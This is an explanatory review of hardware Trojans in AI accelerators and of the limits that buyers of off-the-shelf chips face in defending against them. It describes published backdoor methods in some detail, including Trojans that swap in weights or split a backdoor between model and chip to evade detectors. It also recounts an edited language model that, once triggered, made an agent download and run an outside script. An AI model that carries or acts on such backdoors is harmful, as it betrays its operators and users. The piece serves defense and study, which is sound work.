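# Hardware Trojans in off-the-shelf AI accelerators and system designs that do not trust the chip

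## What a hardware Trojan is and where an AI accelerator sits in a server

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change made to a chip's circuitry during design or manufacture that stays unnoticed until it acts. Researchers have studied hardware Trojans for well over a decade, at first mostly in general-purpose processors and cryptographic chips. Trojans now concern AI as well, because models run on accelerators, which are chips that do the arithmetic of neural networks, such as graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Most organizations that run models buy or rent these chips off the shelf, as finished commercial products, so they control neither the design nor the manufacture.

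Such a buyer has two broad options. The first, substrate-level protection, is to try to make the chip itself trustworthy or prove that it is. The second is to assume that the chip may be malicious and design the system around it so that a Trojan can do little damage. Judging either option requires knowing how a Trojan works and what an accelerator can access.

### Trigger, payload and point of insertion

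*Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2023), a study for the German cybersecurity agency Cyberagentur, defines hardware Trojans as malicious, intentional and stealthy modifications of integrated circuits, which can add, remove or bypass circuitry. A Trojan normally has two parts, a trigger and a payload. The trigger is the condition that activates it, such as a particular input value, a series of inputs, a number of elapsed clock cycles, a sensor reading or a radio signal. The payload is what the Trojan then does. Some Trojans have no trigger and are always on, but *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2024) found few of these among published designs for accelerators, since ordinary testing would probably expose them. A Trojan can be as small as a few gates in a design of billions, according to IEEE's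 *Hardware security*.

Suppose a chip contains a circuit for adding 64-bit numbers. An engineer at the firm that prepares the chip's layout secretly adds a few gates that check whether the first number equals one particular value. If it does, the sum comes out with the wrong sign. The trigger is that value, the payload is the flipped sign, and the point of insertion is the layout stage. The engineer knows the value and can trigger the payload on the first attempt, but a tester who feeds in a billion random numbers per second would need on average 2^64 / 10^9 seconds, or about 585 years, to hit it.

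An accidental flaw resembles a Trojan and can be just as useful to an attacker, but it lacks the intent. Case studies in *Security Evaluation of Hardware Design Synthesis*, from Germany's federal office for information security (BSI), describe how design tools that optimize a circuit can accidentally weaken its protections or make them useless.

A documented remote-management feature is not a hardware Trojan, because it is not secret. Server boards usually carry a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that administrators use to configure and restart the machine. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the interfaces through which an attacker could reach a GPU's settings. The controller is a real risk, but the operator knows it exists and can isolate it.

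Malicious firmware is hostile control software stored on the device. It does not change the circuitry, and the owner can in principle overwrite it, which is impossible with a Trojan in silicon. Gu and colleagues describe how a controller on NVIDIA's H100 checks NVIDIA's digital signature on firmware before launching it. This check stops an outsider who tampers with the file, but not someone inside NVIDIA who can get hostile code signed. Once running, malicious firmware can have much the same effects as a Trojan, so a system design that does not trust the chip should cover both.

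An attacker can also add a chip to the circuit board without altering the original ones. For a BSI study, engineers at the German research institute IHP hid extra chips under the coils and capacitors of a laptop's mainboard to see whether optical inspection would find them. The chips were barely noticeable under a microscope and even on X-ray, according to idw's *Threat from Hardware Trojans* (2024). Solder points and additional conductor tracks could reveal the chips, but a different wiring method made them almost invisible.

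The word "trojan" has a separate meaning in machine learning. NIST, the US standards institute, uses it to mean a malicious modification to a model. That modification is in the numbers that make up the model, so it moves with the model to any chip, while a hardware Trojan stays in the chip whatever model runs on it.

### From request to answer

An inference server, a machine that runs trained models, typically combines one or two ordinary processors with several accelerators. The test machine in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) had a two-socket Intel host and eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs.

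Before the first request arrives, the host processor loads the model's weights, the numbers that the model has learned, into its own memory. It then copies them over PCIe, the bus between a processor and the other devices in the machine, into the accelerator's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The weights stay there, which makes them an unusually convenient target for theft. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) point out in *CloakLM* that the accelerator reads the weights at every pass through the model and never changes them, and that one loaded copy may serve millions of requests.

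A user's prompt then comes in through the network card and lands in host memory. Software on the host converts the text into tokens, numbers that stand for pieces of words, and sends them over PCIe with commands for the accelerator. The accelerator fetches weights from HBM and multiplies matrices, layer after layer. To imitate this work, Asad and Grunseid wrote a small test program with 36 layers of five matrix multiplications each, plus one final multiplication, which took about 181 commands per step of text generation. The accelerator also keeps intermediate values for the conversation, called the KV cache, in its memory. If the model is too large for one chip, several accelerators share the work and exchange partial results over direct links, which NVIDIA calls NVLink, or over a network between racks. The host reads back the next token, and the loop repeats until the answer is complete.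 The host then turns the tokens back into text, and the network card sends the answer out.

The accelerator transfers data over PCIe using direct memory access, which lets it read and write host memory without involving the host processor. The chip also contains small computers of its own. Gu and colleagues identified three in the H100, which together check firmware, manage the chip's resources and sign statements about its identity. NVIDIA publishes little about these controllers, so the researchers inferred their functions by intercepting driver traffic and comparing it with patents.

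How much of this data is readable along the way depends on whether the operator uses confidential computing, a set of hardware features that encrypt data outside the processors and block the machine's administrator from reading it. Asad and Grunseid note that without it, the prompt, the generated tokens, the KV cache and the weights are all plaintext in host memory and on the interconnects. Jain and colleagues believe that most inference runs without confidential computing today because it causes a slowdown of 10 to 20 percent. Asad and Grunseid measured a slowdown of only 1 to 3 percent on a well-configured system (and 30 to 40 percent on a badly configured one), so more operators may adopt it.

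Confidential computing, when enabled, encrypts host memory and PCIe traffic. Asad and Grunseid's Blackwell machine also encrypts NVLink traffic, but NVIDIA left it unencrypted in an eight-GPU mode for the older Hopper generation to gain speed. Sources disagree about the accelerator's own memory (HBM). *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that Blackwell encrypts HBM and Hopper does not. Jain and colleagues, writing later, report that both generations keep plaintext in HBM, protected by access controls, because decrypting at every read would add too much overhead. On the H100, according to ACM Queue, these controls are firewalls that block the host and neighboring GPUs from a protected region of memory. NVIDIA's release notes mention encrypted traffic to external memory in one single-GPU Blackwell mode, so whether HBM is encrypted probably depends on the product and its settings.

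The dispute matters little for a Trojan inside the accelerator. The circuits that multiply matrices need unencrypted numbers, so the chip must hold both weights and prompts in readable form at some point. Arithmetic on encrypted data is possible, but these servers do not use it. Confidential computing also relies on the accelerator to hold the keys and enforce the firewalls. This makes the chip part of the trusted base, the components that must work correctly for a security claim to hold, so a Trojan in it breaks the assumption on which the encryption rests.

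### The hands a chip passes through

Few companies make a chip from start to finish. A vendor's engineers describe the circuit in a specialized programming language and combine their design with blocks licensed from other firms. Software tools convert the description into logic gates and then into a layout, a geometric plan of every transistor and wire. Some vendors hire an outside design house to do this conversion. A factory called a foundry makes the chips from the layout. Other companies package the chips, mount them on boards and ship them.

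Sisejkovic and colleagues scored each of these stages for the effort of inserting a Trojan tailored to the design and for its potential impact. Effort is E = κ/τ, where κ rises from 1 for readable source code to 5 for a finished device that an attacker would have to take apart to understand. The factor τ is 1 inside a trusted company and 2 outside it, where nobody supervises the attacker. Impact is I = τ·δ, where δ is 2 if the attacker can reach the design directly and 1 otherwise. These scores are expert rankings, not measurements.

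| Stage | Who could insert a Trojan | Effort | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's own design team | A rogue engineer | 1–2 | 2 |
| Licensed circuit blocks | The firm that supplies the block | 1–2 | 1 |
| Design tools, used in-house | The toolmaker, or someone who has tampered with the tool | 1–2 | 2 |
| External design house | Its employees | 0.5–1 | 4 |
| Foundry | Its employees, by altering the layout or the transistors | 1.5–2 | 4 |
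| Packaging and assembly | Employees, or the supplier of a companion part | 2 | 2 |
| Firmware | The vendor's programmers or whoever holds the signing key (malicious firmware, strictly speaking) | not scored | not scored |
| Delivery | A distributor or server maker who swaps genuine devices for altered ones | 2.5 | 2 |

The external design house scores worst (1/2 for effort, 2 × 2 for impact) because it may receive the source code and works out of the vendor's sight. The foundry has the same reach but must first interpret a layout. Xue, Gu and colleagues (2020), in *Ten years of hardware Trojans*, identify the testing stage as another opportunity for attack, and BSI's *Analysis of Hardware Manipulations in Distributed Manufacturing Processes* concludes that manipulation is possible at almost every stage of development and production.

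Sisejkovic and colleagues take the chip designer's point of view and treat that company as trusted. This assumption behind the scores does not suit the buyer of an accelerator, to whom the vendor is another outsider. If τ is also set to 2 for the vendor, a rogue engineer with access to the source code scores 0.5 for effort and 4 for impact, the same as the worst case in the table.

The stage at which a Trojan is inserted also determines how many chips carry it. A change to the source code or layout reaches every chip made from it, while a swap in a warehouse affects only the swapped devices. *Information Flow Tracking Methods for Protecting Cyber-Physical Systems against Hardware Trojans* (2023) states that, as a general rule, earlier insertion has a broader impact and a lower cost for the attacker. Early insertion also makes it harder to detect a bad chip by comparing it with others of the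 same design, because they all carry the Trojan.

### What an attacker could want

Security engineers classify the damage a Trojan could do by which of three security goals it violates. Availability means that the service keeps running. A Trojan that counts clock cycles could halt every accelerator from one production run within the same hour, and a milder version could slow them down. Integrity means that the results are correct. A Trojan could alter a few products in a matrix multiplication whenever a certain input appears, so that the model gives a different answer and the server logs no error. Confidentiality means that secrets do not leak. The obvious target is the model's weights, which a Trojan could read from HBM and hide, a little at a time, in data that the server normally sends out.

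An operator notices a dead accelerator immediately, may notice a wrong answer, and may never learn of a leak. This is one reason the three goals need different defenses. Confidential computing addresses only two of them. Gu and colleagues note that it does not protect availability, because whoever controls the host can shut down the service.

### Who the attacker might be

The attacker could be a rogue employee, a corrupt supplier or a state. Lack of knowledge about the chip limits the rogue employee most. Sisejkovic and colleagues separate Trojans that require an understanding of the target design from those that do not. Somebody at a foundry who knows nothing about a chip can still add a gate that inverts a random wire, but the effect is unpredictable, the change may be easy to detect, and the Trojan may never activate. To extract weights or steer a model's answers, an attacker has to know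 where the relevant data pass through the chip. The supplier of a licensed block knows that block thoroughly, though perhaps not what surrounds it.

A state can combine people at several stages. Sisejkovic and colleagues describe a hypothetical attack on an aircraft's control unit in which an insider at the vendor reveals what the chip is for, the design house inserts the Trojan, the assembly plant adds an antenna for the trigger, and an employee of the aircraft maker installs the altered part. They think such cooperation may be more likely than a lone attacker, since each participant has less to do.

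It is unknown whether anyone has used a hardware Trojan outside the laboratory. In January 2023, Sisejkovic and colleagues reported that there were no confirmed cases, only allegations, the best known about a Syrian radar system that failed to warn of an air strike. They doubt that a company would announce finding a Trojan in its products, so the absence of confirmed cases is only weak evidence of safety. Researchers have built working Trojans in silicon, including [several for AI accelerators](#).

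An attacker who has placed a Trojan still has to activate it, and an inference service makes that fairly easy. Most of the accelerator Trojans that Lee and colleagues reviewed respond to particular inputs to the neural network, and anyone can send inputs to a public chatbot.

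## What Trojans in AI accelerators have been shown to do

Steering a model's answers through the chip is harder for an attacker because the chip is often designed before the model exists. *Evil from Within* (Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, 2023) points out that companies design accelerators such as Google's TPU independently of the models that will later run on them, and that a different company often trains those models.

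An early paper, *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018), assumed that the attacker tampers with a chip that already contains the trained model. This may be realistic for a small chip built for one task, but a GPU loads whatever weights its operator supplies. A Trojan can still halt the chip or do other crude damage if the attacker doesn't know the model. But the attacker normally has to know the weights to plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that produces the attacker's chosen answer whenever a certain pattern appears in the input. Two research groups have published ways around this requirement.

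### A Trojan programmed after deployment

Warnecke and colleagues split the attack into two stages. First, someone in the supply chain adds a Trojan that initially does nothing. Once the accelerator is in use, the attacker obtains a copy of the model, works out which weights to change and loads the new values into the Trojan. The Trojan then substitutes these values as the weights enter the chip, but only when that model runs. Different people can insert and program the Trojan, and neither group needs to know the details of the other's work.

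A Trojan has little room to store weights, so the researchers looked for a backdoor that changes as few weights as possible. They trained VGG-16, an image-recognition network, on German traffic signs and tried to make it classify a stop sign as a right-of-way sign whenever a pattern covering 6.25 percent of the image appeared. They computed the backdoor from the model and 30 photographs of stop signs in their own city, without the original training data. In software, changing seven weights gave a success rate of 90 percent. The accelerator rounds weights to 8 bits, which weakened the backdoor. On real hardware, changing 30 weights gave a success rate of 78.15 percent, and the rate leveled off at 83 percent with more than about 40 changed weights.

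The hardware was a commercial accelerator design from Xilinx running on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the owner can reconfigure. The Trojan enlarged the accelerator's circuitry by 0.24 percent and added no run time. Accuracy on ordinary images was about 94 percent, the same as the clean model's after rounding. Warnecke and colleagues report that the 30 weights are 0.069 percent of the model's parameters, but that seems to be their share of the last layer only, which has about 44,000 weights (1,024 units times 43 types of sign). VGG-16 has many millions of weights in total, so their share of the whole model is much smaller.

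Checks on the stored model do not detect the Trojan because the file on disk and the copy in host memory are both unaltered. A cryptographic checksum therefore matches, and a backdoor scanner examines only clean weights. Updating the model may not help for long. The Trojan as built activates only for the exact model it was programmed for, but in software tests its replacement weights still worked well after the researchers had retrained the model slightly.

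Warnecke and colleagues suggest two defenses but tested neither. An operator could compare many of the accelerator's outputs with those of the same rounded model running in software elsewhere, which would reveal that something is wrong but not what triggers it. The operator could instead shuffle the weights before sending them to the chip, which would disable the Trojan without revealing it, because the Trojan could no longer find the weights it is meant to replace.

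The attacker needs a person at the design or manufacturing stage, and later a way to extract the model and program the chip. Warnecke and colleagues think that states and large multinationals could manage both, and mention a car workshop or a remote update as opportunities for the second step. A data center is harder to enter than a parked car, but accelerator vendors regularly send customers new firmware and drivers, which a rogue insider could use. The researchers loaded the replacement weights by reconfiguring the FPGA. A fixed chip such as a GPU cannot be reconfigured this way, so a Trojan there would need its own hidden loading mechanism, which remains untested.

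### A backdoor split between model and chip

The other approach is to change the model so that it signals to the chip. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025; presented at USENIX Security 2026) altered at most three neurons, which are units that each compute a weighted sum, so that they produce unusually high values when an image contains a small square. On its own, the model still classifies these images correctly. A Trojan in the chip monitors the altered neurons and, when their values jump, pushes the final result toward the attacker's choice.

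The tests used four sets of images, from handwritten digits to the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. With the malicious chip, the version that alters one neuron put every image with the square in the wrong class. Without the chip, at most 0.6 percent of these images ended up in that class. Another version spreads the signal over three neurons in different layers, which makes it harder to find for a defender who inspects the first layer. It succeeded in 93 to 100 percent of cases. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than three percentage points.

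The Trojan took up at most 0.10 percent of the accelerator's area. It usually added 0.05 percent or less to power consumption, but 3.39 percent in the smallest accelerator. The circuit is the same size in every chip, so its share shrinks as the chip grows. Amgain and colleagues argue that hardware tests would therefore miss it, but they did not run any.

The researchers tested six backdoor detectors. Neural Cleanse and MNTD, which evaluate a model as a whole, never flagged the altered model in five trials. IBD-PSC and TED, which use access to the model to pick out suspicious inputs, did about as well as random guessing. STRIP and BBCaL need only inputs and outputs, so the researchers could also apply them to the model and malicious chip together, but their results were also close to chance. Retraining the model and pruning its less active neurons did not remove the backdoor. The one-neuron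 version still worked every time, and the three-neuron version worked about 90 percent of the time or more.

Only two of the six detectors provide evidence that moving half of the backdoor into the chip makes it harder to find. Those two, IBD-PSC and TED, reliably caught DFBA, a conventional backdoor that Amgain and colleagues used for comparison. Neural Cleanse and MNTD missed DFBA completely, and STRIP and BBCaL mostly missed it. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* (2026) reports that the same tools catch an ordinary backdoor with the same square almost every time, but that is true only of IBD-PSC and TED.

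Unlike the attack by Warnecke and colleagues, this one also requires the victim to load a model that contains the altered neurons. An operator who downloads weights from a public repository could receive the altered neurons with them. If an operator trains a model and loads the unaltered file, the attack fails unless the vendor's software modifies the weights on the way to the chip. Amgain and colleagues assume that the attacker can modify the weights in this way. On a general-purpose accelerator, their attacker also needs the compiler, the program that translates a model into instructions, to assign the altered neurons to the part of the chip that contains the Trojan. A defender who distrusts the chip should therefore also distrust its vendor's compiler and drivers.

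### Slow loss of accuracy

Experiments have also shown that a hardware Trojan alone can slightly lower a model's accuracy while remaining hard to discover. An earlier paper, *Hu-Fu* (2018), had argued that it could not.

In *FINN-Tro*, Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut (2026) tampered with FINN, a software tool that turns a trained network into an accelerator circuit, to insert a Trojan triggered by a counter. The attacker therefore needs neither a special input nor the model's weights. When the Trojan forced every fifth image into the same class, accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 92.96 to 76.20 percent. This is close to the expected result if four fifths of the answers are as accurate as before and the rest are right about one time in ten (0.8 × 92.96 + 0.2 × 10.12 ≈ 76.4). By the same calculation, a Trojan that corrupts one image in a thousand would lower accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage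 points, and an operator who tracks average accuracy would probably never notice. In another mode, the Trojan stayed on after its first activation, and accuracy dropped to the level of guessing.

FINN's built-in check did not detect any of this. It runs a single input and resets the circuit each time, so the counter never reached five. Long test runs without a reset would have caught this Trojan, but not one whose counter had to reach a much higher number. The extra logic was fairly large, up to 6.71 percent, partly because the accelerator for digits was small. In a larger accelerator for color photographs, it was at most 2.50 percent.

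A more selective method is to corrupt the weights that matter most. In *Tiny Changes, Big Drops*, Grimsholm, Westergren and colleagues ranked the weights of LeNet-5, a small image-recognition network, by how strongly a change in each would affect the model's error. They then built six Trojans that tamper with weights over time. On an FPGA, the Trojans cut accuracy by up to 83.6 percentage points, to as low as 15.2 percent, while adding about 0.30 percent more logic. According to an IEEE summary of the work, such a decline is hard to notice because the accelerator seems to function normally and each step is tiny. Defenders can also use the ranking to decide which weights to protect first.

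Heidary and Joardar (2026), in *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition*, made a hardware Trojan without adding circuitry, by swapping the input wires of adders inside the chip's multipliers. Since A + B equals B + A, the sums remain correct, but certain transistors spend more time under electrical stress and wear out sooner. This wear triggers the Trojan by slowing the transistors, so some results arrive too late and the chip uses wrong numbers.

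In simulations, accuracy hardly changed at first, because chipmakers leave a safety margin for normal aging. After four years, the average accuracy loss was 51 percent for image networks and 14 percent for BERT, a small language model. Checking a new chip's arithmetic would not reveal the Trojan, because the arithmetic is correct. Chips of the same design that do the same work would tend to fail around the same time, so a spare from the same batch that has been running alongside the others offers little protection.

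### Language models

No published work appears to demonstrate a Trojan inside an accelerator that steers a large language model. The closest work is on Trojans that reduce a model's accuracy. Besides the BERT simulation, it includes a 2026 article in *IEEE Micro* on Trojans in accelerators for transformers, the type of network behind language models. Ahmed and colleagues, who cite the article, say it achieved a severe loss of accuracy with very little extra hardware. *Secure eFPGA-Enabled Edge LLM Inference* (2026) lists what an attacker could target in a language-model accelerator, including the weights, the KV cache and the chip's internal control code, but it presents these as threats to defend against, not as experimental results.

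Microsoft's Dimitris Papailiopoulos has shown that parts of such an attack work without a malicious chip. He changed ten neurons in a language model with eight billion parameters, according to TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'*. Running as an agent, the model worked normally for three turns. Then a "connection refused" error from a server triggered the attack, and the model told the computer to download and run an outside script. Papailiopoulos edited the weights in software, so a checksum would expose the change, but the Trojan by Warnecke and colleagues makes the same kind of edit inside the chip, where a checksum can't detect it. To change ten neurons, that Trojan would need room for far more than 30 weights, since each neuron in a model of this size has thousands, but this is still a tiny fraction of eight billion.

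An attacker may not have to change the weights. *CacheTrap* (2025) describes how flipping one bit in the KV cache can trigger behavior the attacker has chosen. The cache is temporary, so the attack leaves no trace in the prompt or the weights. The method disturbs the memory from outside, which is difficult to do precisely, but a Trojan in the accelerator could write to the cache directly.

Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* reports that the security firm Eclypsium tampered with model weights in the memory of an Nvidia computing platform. One model then assigned a much higher probability to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and another told a user with chest pain to stay at home. The attacker needed network access to one of the server's management or data-processing chips, and certain security settings had to be off. An Nvidia spokesperson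 replied that the scenarios were not new to the industry and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Such protections can probably stop an attacker who comes in over the network, but a Trojan in the accelerator would already be inside them.

### How far the experiments reach

The Trojans described above have all run on small models, and no group manufactured a chip containing one.

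| Work | Most demanding test | Where the Trojan ran | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnecke and colleagues | VGG-16 on traffic signs | FPGA | Chip design or manufacture, then a device in use |
| Amgain and colleagues | VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on ImageNet | Circuit designed in software, not manufactured | The chip and the model's weights |
| Ahmed and colleagues | 12-layer network on small photographs | FPGA | The tool that generates the circuit |
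| Grimsholm and colleagues | LeNet-5 | FPGA | Chip design or manufacture |
| Heidary and Joardar | BERT on judging the sentiment of sentences | Simulation | The foundry or a supplier of circuit blocks |

It is uncertain whether these results carry over to data-center GPUs. Warnecke and colleagues argue that their attack would also work on fixed accelerator chips such as Google's TPU, whose architecture resembles the Xilinx design. They did not test this, and a GPU is designed differently from a TPU. Amgain and colleagues exclude GPUs because their study focuses on small devices with specialized chips. A large language model's weights are also split across several accelerators, and software may place them differently each time, which would make it harder for a Trojan to locate the right ones.

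On the other hand, academics use FPGAs largely because they are accessible. Academics lack the access that an insider at Nvidia or its foundry would have to modify a GPU design, so the lack of GPU experiments is weak evidence of how hard the attack would be for such an insider. If anything, the overhead figures favor the attacker, because a Trojan that takes up a fraction of a percent of a small accelerator would take up a far smaller share of a chip with billions of transistors. Most of these experiments also concern integrity, and none extracted a model's weights, so they do not show how quickly or quietly a Trojan could leak them.

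### The public record of real cases

Amgain and colleagues argue that their attack is realistic, citing "documented silicon backdoors" in military-grade FPGAs and in secure boot modules, which check a device's software at startup. Neither example is clearly a hardware Trojan.

The military chip is the ProASIC3, an FPGA from the American company Actel. In 2012 Sergei Skorobogatov of the University of Cambridge and Christopher Woods reported that they had found an undocumented way into the chip, which they called a backdoor. They said that an attacker with the secret key protecting it could bypass the chip's security and reach the customer's design. Microsemi, which had bought Actel, denied having designed any feature to circumvent its customers' security. It said the researchers had found an internal factory-testing facility that was disabled in all shipped devices. The dispute is mainly about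 intent. A test mode that a manufacturer builds for its own use is not a hardware Trojan, although an attacker who obtains the key could use it as one.

The secure boot module example comes from Cisco. In 2019 Red Balloon Security disclosed that an attacker could alter the FPGA that secures startup on many Cisco devices. This was a vulnerability in a legitimate design, and there is no sign that anyone planted it.

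The best-known allegation about servers is from October 2018, when *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese operatives had hidden tiny chips on circuit boards made for the American manufacturer Supermicro, and that Apple and Amazon were among the companies affected. All three companies denied it. The US Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt their denials, and an outside firm hired by Supermicro found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by the story and published further reports, including one in 2021, but nobody has publicly produced one of the chips. Even if the report is accurate, it describes an extra chip on a board rather than a Trojan inside an existing chip.

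No Trojan in a commercial AI chip appears to have been publicly confirmed. Amgain and colleagues acknowledge that there are no widely observed incidents involving deep-learning accelerators. China suspects Nvidia of building remote shutdown functions into its chips, but this remains an allegation, which Nvidia denies.

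## Why the buyer of an off-the-shelf chip cannot rule out a Trojan

No Trojan has been confirmed in a commercial AI chip, but this is less reassuring because buyers are unable to look for one. Ruling out a Trojan requires knowing which circuits a chip should contain and establishing that the delivered chip contains exactly those. A company that commissions its own chip knows most of the design and can influence the manufacturing, while a buyer of finished accelerators has neither advantage.

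### Commissioning a chip and buying one

| | Company that commissions a chip | Buyer of finished accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Design files | Has the source code and layout, except for some licensed blocks | Has a data sheet and the vendor's software |
| Foundry | Chooses it and negotiates security terms | Accepts the vendor's choice |
| Checks before manufacture | Can search the design for suspicious circuits | None |
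| Built-in defenses | Can add them to the design | Gets whatever the vendor included |
| Checks after delivery | Can compare chips with the layout | Can compare chips only with one another |
| Remedy after a suspicion | Can change the design or the foundry | Can switch to one of a few other vendors |

The buyer's main obstacle is probably the lack of design files. As Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain in *TroLLoc*, many methods for finding Trojans in finished chips need a golden reference, a chip known to be clean. Nobody has such a chip if the foundry is under suspicion. A company that commissioned the chip can at least compare it with the layout it sent to the foundry. A buyer can compare it only with other accelerators, which may carry the same Trojan.

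A vendor could in theory show its layout to an important customer. But the layout is one of the vendor's most valuable secrets, and the customer would still have to prove that the delivered chips match it.

Changing vendors is difficult as well. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft, describes the supply chain for AI hardware as "high-volume, concentrated, and poorly secured" and attributes this to intense demand. It warns that states may target accelerators to install backdoors, but leaves supply-chain security to a separate project. AMD's Helios rack gives buyers an alternative to NVIDIA, according to VentureBeat, but the Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes the main chips for both companies. Switching from NVIDIA to AMD therefore protects against a rogue engineer at NVIDIA but not one at TSMC.

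The buyer's remaining option is to develop its own chip. Guo and Tomlinson observe that model developers and inference providers increasingly do this, as Google does with its TPUs. This gives them the design files, but most still depend on TSMC for manufacturing, and many hire an outside design house, the stage that scored worst in the ranking by Sisejkovic and colleagues. Most organizations also cannot afford to develop an advanced accelerator, which takes years and typically costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Owning the factory too would cost far more. GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, has invested over $16 billion in its plant in Malta, New York, since 2011.

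### Trusted foundries

The US Department of Defense has the same problem with chips for weapons and satellites, so it accredits factories whose staff and procedures meet its security rules. In 2023 it accredited GlobalFoundries' Malta plant as a Category 1A Trusted Supplier. According to GlobalFoundries (2023), the plant needed strict security processes, equipment and oversight to protect sensitive information. Janes reports that the department has signed three long-term agreements with the company, the first two for ten years each.

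Foundry accreditation makes it harder for an employee to alter a layout unnoticed, but it doesn't prove that any particular chip is free of Trojans. It also doesn't cover the design, so an accredited foundry will manufacture a Trojan that a rogue engineer or the supplier of a licensed block has already inserted.

For AI chips, the bigger obstacle is that the manufacturing processes at Malta are old. The industry names its process generations in nanometers, and smaller numbers mean denser circuits. GlobalFoundries gave up developing a 7-nanometer process in 2018, and its most advanced process at Malta is a 12-nanometer one. TSMC makes NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs on a 4-nanometer process and the newer Rubin GPUs on a 3-nanometer one. NVIDIA's V100, released in 2017, gives a rough idea of what 12 nanometers allows. TSMC made it on a process of that generation, and it has 21 billion transistors,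 while a Blackwell GPU has 208 billion.

The gap may narrow. In 2024 the US government awarded Intel up to $3 billion under the Secure Enclave program to make advanced chips for defense. TSMC has also started making Blackwell chips in Arizona, but US factories are not automatically accredited.

Even a fully modern trusted foundry would not help most buyers, because they have no chip design to send there. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) also notes that private companies can use the Trusted Foundry program only if they are working for the government.

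### Supply-chain controls in the SL5 standard

The draft SL5 standard (version 0.1, March 2026) is for AI companies that want to protect their models from the most capable states. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to work and a budget of up to $1 billion. Its supply-chain controls are about as demanding as a private company could realistically meet, but none of them rules out a Trojan.

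One control is supplier diversity. Thiergart and colleagues ask companies to avoid depending on a single supplier for critical components "where feasible", and to compensate in other ways where the market offers too little choice. For the devices that encrypt traffic between buildings, they require two different manufacturers on every link. Two encryptors in series protect the data as long as one of them is uncompromised. But if a company runs the same model on accelerators from two vendors, a Trojan in either can leak the weights, so diversity helps with availability and integrity but can make confidentiality worse.

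The standard also requires companies to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. Testers check that the chip blocks the host from protected memory, produces valid attestations and rejects unsigned firmware. Sampling is weak against an attacker who swaps a few devices in a warehouse. If a fraction f of the chips is bad and the company tests n of them, the chance of picking at least one bad chip is 1 − (1 − f)^n. With one bad chip in a hundred and a sample of 50, this is about 39 percent, and the company would have to test about 300 chips to reach 95 percent. A Trojan in the layout would be in every sampled chip, but the tests would miss a dormant one because they check only the advertised features, which it leaves intact.

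Physical inspection, before first use and periodically afterward, is meant to find what such tests miss. The standard suggests X-rays, material analysis and electrical testing. These can expose a counterfeit or an added component, but a few extra gates among billions are much harder to find, especially without the chip's layout. Another control, a list of approved manufacturers, keeps out counterfeits but not genuine chips that contain a Trojan.

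The standard's most direct control against Trojans requires the chip's maker to use anti-tamper technology throughout design, manufacturing and integration. Thiergart and colleagues justify this by warning that an attacker who can modify a chip during manufacturing can install backdoors "that bypass all other security mechanisms". Such a backdoor could therefore bypass many of the standard's other protections for accelerators, such as memory isolation and signed code, because they are features of the chip itself. The buyer can write the anti-tamper requirement into a contract, extend it to subcontractors and ask that the maker's hardware developers be screened. But the evidence of compliance comes mostly from the maker, and the attacker may be an insider there.

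A buyer also needs unusual influence to obtain such terms. Security features have to be in the design before tapeout, when the finished layout goes to the foundry, so a customer has to negotiate years before delivery. A leading AI company that orders hundreds of thousands of GPUs may manage this, but a hospital or university probably can't. Thiergart and colleagues themselves list it as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

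### Protections that only a designer can add

Researchers have proposed several ways to make a chip more resistant to Trojans. All of them require changes to its design or manufacturing, so a buyer benefits only if the vendor has adopted them.

In split manufacturing, an advanced but untrusted foundry makes the transistors and the lowest layers of wiring, and a trusted factory adds the upper layers. The foundry gets a layout with many connections missing, which makes it harder to work out what each part of the circuit does and where a Trojan would be useful. An attacker can still guess many of the missing connections from the distances between gates, because design software tends to place connected gates near each other. The trusted factory must also be able to finish the foundry's wafers, which is difficult for the most advanced chips. No vendor of AI accelerators is known to use the method.

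Logic locking hides the function of a circuit behind a secret key. On a wire carrying a bit w, the designer inserts a gate that outputs w ⊕ k, where k is one bit of the key and ⊕ means "exclusive or". The bit passes through unchanged if k is 0 and flips if k is 1. On other wires the designer uses the opposite gate, for which 1 is the correct value. With 128 such gates there are 2^128 possible keys, and the chip malfunctions if the key is wrong. A trusted party loads the correct key after manufacturing, so the foundry never has it and can't be sure what the circuit does.

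Wang and colleagues describe several methods that predict key bits from the structure of the circuit, so attackers don't have to try every key. One method, MuxLink, trains a machine-learning model on the unlocked parts of a chip and uses it to guess which connections in the locked parts are real. A foundry that knows about the locking could therefore remove it and then insert the Trojan. Packing the chip densely doesn't reliably prevent the insertion either, because a published Trojan called A2 may need only 20 of the small slots for logic cells, and even very dense layouts have that many left.

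*TroLLoc* combines locking with a hardened layout to address these weaknesses. Wang and colleagues report that it withstood key-guessing attacks and attempts to insert Trojans into benchmark circuits from two design contests. But they consider only attackers at the foundry. An insider at the vendor works with the unlocked design and may have the key, so locking gives the buyer far less protection from the vendor than it gives the vendor from its foundry.

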